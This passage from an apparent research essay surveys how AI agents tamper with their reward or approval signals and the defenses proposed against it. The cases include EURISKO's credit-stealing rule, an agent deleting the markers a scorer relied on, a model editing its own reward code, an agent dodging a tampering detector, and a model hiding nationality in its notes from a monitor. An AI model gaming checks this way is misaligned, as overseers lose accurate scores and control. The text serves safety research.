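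In Lenat's program EURISKO, one new rule quickly rose to almost the highest possible worth. Lenat found that it looked for valuable discoveries made by other rules and added its own name to the list of discoverers, so the program gave it credit for them. This was tampering, because the rule falsified the records that determined its worth. Such a rule could emerge without any intention to cheat, because EURISKO produced many rules and favoured those with high scores. Lenat responded by putting a small part of the code where the rules couldn't change it.

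EURISKO resembles the self-modifying AI in the original question more closely than most newer systems do. It evaluated its rules internally, and those rules could alter the records the evaluation used. But a rule's worth was a simple tally of its usefulness, not a learned judgment about what people would approve of, and the rule had no wider aims that would give it a reason to protect its position.

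The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a language model to rewrite the code of a programming agent. It tests the new versions and keeps a collection of them to build on. In one experiment, the researchers tried to stop the agent from claiming that it had used software tools when it hadn't. They scored it with a program that looked for special markers in its records. One version removed the markers, so the program could no longer detect false claims and gave it a perfect score even though the problem remained.

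Here the agent tampered with the input to an external scorer, much as Dana's assistant did when it hid her complaints in a folder. The scoring program was intact, but it depended on records that the agent's own code produced. It is less clear than with EURISKO whether planning was involved. A language model wrote the edit and could have reasoned about its effect on the score. But the selection process would have favoured the edit for its high score even if the model had made it for another reason.

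Developers now use similar loops in ordinary software. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system in which one AI repeatedly rewrites the instructions for another, while a language model judges the results. The first AI detected that the judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, and changed the instructions so that every explanation began with a standard paragraph full of them. The explanations scored higher but were no better. The AI gamed the judge without breaking any rules or modifying the judge itself.

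In some early tests of these systems, agents with access to files found the saved results of previous evaluations and could read the answers. This made the judge's scores meaningless as a measure of ability, though the judge itself was again unchanged.

The judge also looked more reliable than it was. The developers adjusted it on 15 folders of code until it agreed exactly with human labels 80 percent of the time. On the full set of 54 folders, it agreed only 52 percent of the time. Designers could similarly overestimate the reliability of an approval classifier if they tested it on the examples they had used to tune it. A system that searches for high scores would then have many more mistakes to find than they expected.

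### Editing the reward function

A clearer case of a language model rewriting its own reward comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious dishonesty, from flattering a user's political views to falsely marking checklist items as done. They then put the model in a new situation where it had access to the code that calculated its reward, which they hadn't trained it to edit.

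The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 percent. In 7 of those, it also altered the tests that might have revealed the change. A comparison model given only ordinary helpfulness training never changed its reward in 100,000 trials.

A rate of 0.14 percent is low, but an assistant might have many opportunities. If each carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one edit in 1,000 opportunities would be about 75 percent. The figure isn't a reliable estimate for Dana's assistant, because the researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty beforehand and made the reward code easy to find, and language models have become far more capable since 2024.

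Here the model tampered with the reward function itself. Training pressure explains this less directly than it explains grade inflation, because the model had never received a reward for editing that code. It had learned something more general from the earlier tasks. In some trials it also wrote out its reasoning about the reward before making the edit, which is better evidence of planning than anything in the experiments on confidence or voting.

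The experiment differs from an agent rewriting an approval classifier in two ways. The code in the experiment calculated a score for a task and didn't predict what anyone would think of the model's behavior. It also didn't evaluate the model's plans, so it couldn't have given the edit a low score in advance. To test whether disapproval can protect a classifier, researchers would have to give an agent a learned model of somebody's approval, use that model to score the agent's plans, and give the agent permission to change it.

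## Can design or training remove the incentive to tamper?

An agent gains from tampering only if its choices or its training depend on the altered scores. In 2014 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an "approval-directed agent", whose choices wouldn't depend on such scores. Before each action, the agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each option after thinking it over at length, then takes the option with the highest estimate.

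Suppose Dana's AI assistant considers flattering her for a month until she approves of everything it does. If the assistant chooses actions to get high ratings in the future, this is a good plan. But if it is approval-directed, it chooses actions according to whether Dana would approve of them today, and she would reject this one. The ratings she would give after a month of flattery don't affect the decision.

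### Judging plans in advance

Byrnes returned to this idea in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*. Following the researcher Abram Demski, he compares it with current reward function optimization, in which an agent uses its present reward function to evaluate any plan to edit that function. In the approval-directed version, the present overseer judges any plan to manipulate the overseer. In principle, this removes the motive for every kind of tampering that Dana would object to if told beforehand, including corrupting her feedback, editing the classifier and building a laxer successor.

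In practice, Dana couldn't judge all the plans. Byrnes points out that even a person going about their day considers several plans a second, so a useful amount of AI work might require billions or trillions of judgments. Many of the plans would also be expressed in terms of the AI's own model of the world, which people can't read. A learned approval classifier would have to judge the plans in Dana's place, and it would have all the usual weaknesses. Byrnes lists this as an open problem.

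The other problem he lists is lost capability. An AI that is inventing new technology may have ideas that its overseer has no concepts for, and a faithful imitation of the overseer can't evaluate them. Even in a simpler task like chess, an approval-directed program plays the moves its overseer would think are good, which may not be the best moves. One reader of the post suggested rewarding the AI for explanations that the simulated overseer can understand, so that the overseer could learn the new concept or reject it as nonsense. That might recover some of the lost capability, but it would also reward explanations that are persuasive and wrong.

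Byrnes thinks people already do something like this when they act out of pride. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval and might be sure he could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. But as soon as Alex thinks of the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, which makes him less inclined to try it. Byrnes takes this as evidence that a mind can be generally intelligent and still judge its plans by imagined approval. One reader asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is good, since an imaginary Hugh never learns that he was wrong.

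### Asking about a different action

A learned substitute for Dana needs training data, and the assistant may be able to corrupt that data. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a training method for agents that can influence all their feedback. At each step, the agent picks two actions independently, using the same probabilities for both. It carries out one and asks for approval of the other. Training then changes only how likely the agent is to choose the action it asked about.

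Decoupled approval is meant to stop an action from influencing its own score. A person could also do this by approving every action before the agent takes it, but the agent would have to wait for each verdict. With decoupled approval, the agent can act immediately.

Suppose Dana's assistant can either work, which deserves a score of 0.7, or tamper, which deserves 0. Tampering changes any score that arrives at that step to 1. Under standard training, the assistant requests a score for the action it has just taken. It receives 0.7 for working and 1 for tampering, so training favours tampering.

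Now suppose training is decoupled and the assistant currently tampers 20 percent of the time. When it asks about work, the average reading is

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.76.

When it asks about tampering, the average is

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20.

Tampering raises the readings for both questions, which gives it no advantage over work. The gap between the two averages is 0.7 × (1 − p), where p is the probability of tampering. Work therefore scores higher unless the assistant always tampers, but the difference that training relies on shrinks as tampering becomes more common.

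Uesato and colleagues prove their result for a slightly different kind of tampering, which adds a fixed amount to the reading instead of replacing it. With that kind, the gap stays at 0.7 no matter how often the assistant tampers. The method depends on tampering affecting all questions alike, which it does in both cases.

### Tampering that favours itself

Some edits would favour one answer over another. The assistant might rewrite the classifier so that it gives 1 to tampering and 0 to work. The average readings would then be

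- 0.7 × (1 − p) for work
- p for tampering

Tampering scores higher than work once p, the assistant's probability of tampering, exceeds 0.7 / 1.7, or about 41 percent. At 20 percent, work scores 0.56 and tampering 0.20, so training makes tampering rarer. At 50 percent, tampering scores 0.50 and work 0.35, so training makes tampering more common. The outcome therefore depends on the assistant's initial probability of tampering. This is 50 percent, already above the threshold, if the assistant begins by choosing at random between working and tampering, but only 1 percent if tampering is one of a hundred equally likely actions.

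Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing. They consider their assumption too strong for many real situations, but suspect the method would still work if these actions are rare enough. Self-aggrandizing actions may be fairly natural for an approval signal. For example, if the assistant persuades Dana that her classifier is too strict, she will approve more of loosening it but no more of any other action.

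Pooling feedback from different periods can make tampering look better than work, even when tampering affects all questions in the same way. Suppose the assistant tampers 90 percent of the time in March and 10 percent in April, and asks 100 questions each month in the same proportions.

| | Questions about work | Average reading for work | Questions about tampering | Average reading for tampering |
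| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | 10 | 0.97 | 90 | 0.90 |
| April | 90 | 0.73 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Both months | 100 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.82 |

Tampering has the higher average overall, even though work has the higher average in each month, because most of the questions about tampering came in March, when nearly all the readings were inflated. Uesato and colleagues found this effect in a toy problem with a version of their method that learns a value for each action. They corrected it by giving more weight to answers about actions that the agent seldom asks about. With the correction, the agent favoured the intended action more than 80 percent of the time in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 15 without it.

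### Apples and movable blocks

They also tested the method in a simulated 3D world. The agent collects small apples worth 1 point each, and can stand on a sensor to unlock a room with a large apple worth 10. The agent's feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks in the same world, so the agent can change its feedback by pushing them. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts all later ones. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent saw was ever off by more than 10.

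| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard RL with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action just taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupled approval avoided tampering as well as rewards that the agent couldn't alter, so the remaining 6 percent may be mostly accidental. The version that learns a value for each action tampered more often, in 12 percent of episodes, compared with 26 percent when it requested approval for the action just taken. The evaluator didn't try to recognise or punish tampering in any of these approval experiments, which is encouraging because designers often won't recognise it either. The method worked even though tampering in this world doesn't exactly fit the assumption in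 the proofs.

However, most of the improvement over standard RL came before decoupling was added. The agents that learned from approval looked only one step ahead, so they had no reason to seek out the blocks. They collected apples as intended and threw a block only if they came across one on the way.

The judge in these experiments was also much better than Dana would be. It was a neural network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, and it answered questions throughout roughly 100 million steps of training, which a person couldn't do. Each question would also be harder for Dana, who would have to imagine the results of an action that the assistant didn't take. Uesato and colleagues mention other approval-based methods that learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, but running somebody's affairs is more complicated than those games.

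### Penalties for tampering

For the agent with the penalty, the researchers trained a tampering detector on labelled examples. It caught every episode with tampering when tested on a standard RL agent it hadn't seen before. They then used it to train a new agent, subtracting points for suspected tampering and ending the episode if the detector was more than 50 percent sure. The new agent eventually learned to spin between the two blocks and nudge each a little at a time. In 46 percent of episodes, it tampered without the detector stopping it.

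With the same detector, the penalty reduced tampering from 6 to 2 percent in an agent whose rewards came from outside the simulated world and who gained nothing by moving the blocks. A penalty may therefore be better at discouraging accidental tampering than at stopping an agent that benefits whenever the detector misses its tampering.

Researchers have also tried to train the behaviour out of language models. The model that Denison and colleagues rewarded for dishonesty sometimes went on to edit its own reward. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that the editing was already rare, but that neither retraining the model to stop gaming the easier tasks nor training it to be harmless eliminated it.

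### Edits that last

In the worked example, each act of tampering affected only one reading. If Dana's assistant could permanently edit its classifier, the effect on decoupled training would depend on the edit.

If the edit adds 0.3 to every later score, work still scores 0.7 more than tampering, and training continues to favour work. If it sets every later score to 1, work and tampering score the same, so training favours neither and can't correct any other bad habits. If the edit gives 1 to tampering and 0 to work, training favours tampering from then on, however rarely the assistant tampers. The 41 percent threshold offers no protection because a single edit is enough. An assistant that makes such an edit on 1 percent of its steps has a 63 percent chance of making at least one in its first 100 steps, possibly before training has had time to reduce the rate.

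The assistant might also rewrite the training method. Decoupling depends on an instruction to choose the question separately from the action. If the assistant changed that instruction so that it always asked about the action it had just taken, the algorithm would revert to standard approval training.

Decoupled approval gives the assistant no reward for this edit unless the judge approves of it. But the assistant might have another reason to make it, such as protecting its learned desires from further training. Decoupling affects what training reinforces, but it doesn't control how a capable agent acts on desires it already has.

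### Rewarding one step at a time

The training method that David Lindner described on AXRP is an attempt to remove the motive for longer schemes. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Training is short-sighted, because it strengthens or weakens each action according to the reward for that step alone. The approval is far-sighted, because an overseer estimates how useful the step will be later and adds that to the reward:

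reward for a step = immediate result + overseer's estimate of its future usefulness.

In the earlier ten-step example, an agent that added up all its future scores preferred to edit the classifier. Under MONA, the nine rewards that follow the edit don't affect how strongly training reinforces it. Even if Dana mistakes the edit for useful maintenance and awards it 0.1, it still scores less than honest work, which gets 0.7 plus whatever she adds for its future usefulness.

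Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to control all its later rewards, while MONA limits the incentive to the current step. Within that step, the agent can still gain by manipulating the overseer, for example by making an action sound more useful than it is.

One experiment with MONA closely resembles the case of an assistant that helps set its own standard. A language model read a programming problem, wrote tests for a solution, and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for writing valid and correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary RL, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass, such as a set in which every test had the same answer. It earned high rewards, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the model earned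 less reward but wrote much better code.

In another experiment, a model had to accept or reject loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. A monitor searched the model's notes for references to nationality. Ordinary RL taught the model to encode the nationality in its notes in a way the monitor missed, while MONA didn't. Both experiments had only two steps, and the researchers designed them so that cheating required both.

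MONA doesn't help when an agent can cheat in one step. If Dana's assistant could edit its classifier and collect a score of 1 in the same step, it would score higher than the 0.7 it gets for honest work. The agents in the apple experiment that threw a block when they came across one did much the same thing. Decoupling helps in these cases, as long as the tampering doesn't skew scores in favour of tampering, because the score for throwing a block would come from a question asked independently of the throw. Designers could use both methods, but they would also need to keep the steps small, since one instruction such as "reorganise all the software on this laptop" could contain an entire scheme.

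Flattery often takes only a single step too, so MONA doesn't prevent it. It also doesn't remove desires the agent acquired elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a character of its own might pursue long schemes that its RL training never encouraged.

An agent trained with MONA also misses good strategies that the overseer can't appreciate in advance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would have given the move little approval, so an agent trained with MONA probably wouldn't have learned to play it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend using MONA on today's systems, because the dangers from them are limited. They propose it for future, strongly superhuman systems, for which they think losing some good ideas may be acceptable.

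### Keeping results out of the forecast

The overseer's estimate in MONA has to be a forecast. It can come from careful research or even a prediction market, but it must not use what happened after the agent acted. Otherwise the estimate would bring later rewards back into the agent's training.

Suppose Dana's approval of a step combines her forecast for the next nine steps with the scores that the classifier later records for them. After honest work, the forecast and the recorded total are both 6.3. After an edit, she forecasts 0, but the recorded total is 9 because the edited classifier gives every step a 1. If the recorded scores have weight w, the edit gets 9w in total, and honest work gets 7, which is 0.7 for the current step plus 6.3 for the next nine. The edit therefore scores higher if w is more than about 78 percent. Farquhar and colleagues found in experiments that cheating over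 several steps could return when approval depended on outcomes, even though training still optimized only one step ahead.

This is a problem for an approval classifier that is supposed to learn from experience. Dana gets better at judging pension advice by seeing how earlier advice turned out, and she can use what she has learned in later forecasts. But if the assistant produced the evidence she learned from, the assistant may have influenced those forecasts too.

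*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines what happens when the overseer is less than ideal. The environment is a 4 × 4 grid in which an agent should put one box in a hole while a camera watches. The agent can also block the camera with another box and then score twice. In data released with the original MONA study, an agent trained with ordinary RL cheated by blocking the camera in 91.5 percent of trials and did the task as intended in 7.7 percent. With MONA and an ideal overseer, the agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9 percent of trials.

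Heath then replaced the ideal overseer with noisy and misspecified versions, and with classifiers trained on examples. Heavy cheating didn't return in any of the pilot runs. But most agents in these runs just failed at the task, and the best run with a learned classifier produced the intended behaviour only 11.9 percent of the time.

The absence of cheating is hard to interpret because an agent that can barely push a box can't carry out a plan to block a camera either. The pilot runs had at most 3,072 training steps, versus about a million in the original study, and most configurations were run only once. Heath acknowledges that with more training the agents might have learned the task or learned to cheat.

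Training the learned approval also required knowing what cheating looked like, which designers may not know. The approval was the difference between the predicted likelihood that the agent would do the task as intended and the predicted likelihood that it would cheat, and the second predictor had to be trained to recognise cheating. MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't need to recognise cheating, so using this predictor loses some of that advantage.

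### When the assistant changes Dana

None of these methods fully deals with an assistant that changes what Dana likes. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) addresses this problem directly. Hibbard's agent learns a model of the world that includes its own past calculations of how good things were, and uses it to predict how an action, including an upgrade to itself, would affect its future calculations. The agent gets the values by simulating people who look at a course of events and rate it.

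The designer has to decide which version of those people should do the rating. If the agent always uses people as they are at the time, it keeps up with their changing values, but it can also gain by making them easier to please. If it uses people as they were on a fixed date, it has no reason to change them. But the designer would want to move that date forward occasionally, and the agent might remove the part of its design that does so, because its present choices depend on the date currently set.

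Hibbard proposes that the agent rely on the ratings people would have given just before each action, and assign a value of 0 to any action that changes people in a way that raises their ratings. The agent measures this change by comparing how people would rate the same events before and after the action. If Dana would have rated last month 0.6 before a conversation with her assistant and 0.8 after it, the conversation raised her rating by 0.2 without improving the month.

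Hibbard offers three versions of the rule. The strictest forbids a rise at any later time. Another allows some rises as long as the average change isn't positive. The last gives more weight to later changes, so a lasting upward trend counts against the action. Suppose the assistant gives Dana some advice, and we compare her ratings of the same events over the next three weeks.

| Change in Dana's rating in weeks 1, 2 and 3 | No rise at any time | Average not above zero | Later weeks count for more |
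| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +0.1, −0.2, 0 | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| −0.2, 0, +0.1 | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |

In the last column, the change in week 2 counts double and the change in week 3 counts triple. The totals are −0.3 for the advice in the first row and +0.1 for the advice in the second.

The rule would catch the weeks of flattery about a risky investment. It also covers an AI that creates new people who are easier to please, a possibility Hibbard mentions. But it would stop the assistant from teaching Dana enough about bookkeeping to appreciate its careful accounts, since her ratings would rise. It also wouldn't penalize the assistant for making her harder to please.

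The rule can also fail if the assistant simulates Dana incorrectly. The assistant assigns the zeros to past actions and must infer which future actions are similar, so it might miss an unfamiliar kind of manipulation. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that such an agent will never corrupt human values, and suggests that designers may have to settle for estimating the probability that it will.

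### Keeping the classifier out of reach

The simplest remedy is to run the classifier where the agent can't write to it. Lenat did this when he moved a small part of EURISKO's code to where its rules couldn't change it. In the apple experiment, the agent that couldn't alter its rewards had the highest score, so the protection needn't reduce ability.

Keeping the classifier separate prevents the assistant from editing the classifier's weights, lowering its threshold or overwriting its score, unless the assistant finds a security flaw. For a self-modifying AI, designers would also have to protect the program that connects the scores to its training, because an intact classifier doesn't help if the AI can ignore its scores. They would need the same safeguards for a successor, so the assistant shouldn't set up the new device itself.

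A classifier that reads an assistant's thoughts is difficult to separate completely from the assistant. Designers can send the classifier a copy of the assistant's internal states and block any traffic in the other direction. But the assistant still produces those states, and a self-modifying assistant could change what they mean or send a misleading copy. An outside classifier that sees only finished plans would avoid this problem, but it couldn't detect intentions.

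Separating evaluation from the rest of the system does not eliminate gaming either. *DeepInnovator* (2026) describes a system for training an AI to develop research ideas, in which one model suggests improvements and another decides whether the revised idea is better. The AI can't raise its score just by repeating the adviser's phrases, because the adviser has no part in the scoring, but it could still learn what the scoring model overrates. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites research in which one model repeatedly revised its work while another judged it, and the scores kept rising as the true quality fell. This can happen without changing the first model's weights, because the model adapts to the judge's reactions within a single session. Africa and Ting also found that a model could still overrate its own summaries when its grades had no effect on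 its reward.

Separation makes mistakes slower to correct. If the assistant notices that the classifier overrates cancelled appointments, it can't fix the mistake itself. It could propose a change for Dana or an engineer to make, but they would have to understand the change well enough to know that it corrected the classifier rather than loosened it.

The classifier also has to keep learning from Dana's ratings, and so far the assistant has chosen what she rates and when. A separate program could instead pick actions at random from a log that the assistant can't edit, and send them to her at random times. This would hardly reduce the assistant's capability, and the classifier would no longer learn mainly from ratings Dana gave the assistant's best work on Friday evenings. Dana would still have to notice what was wrong with the actions she saw.
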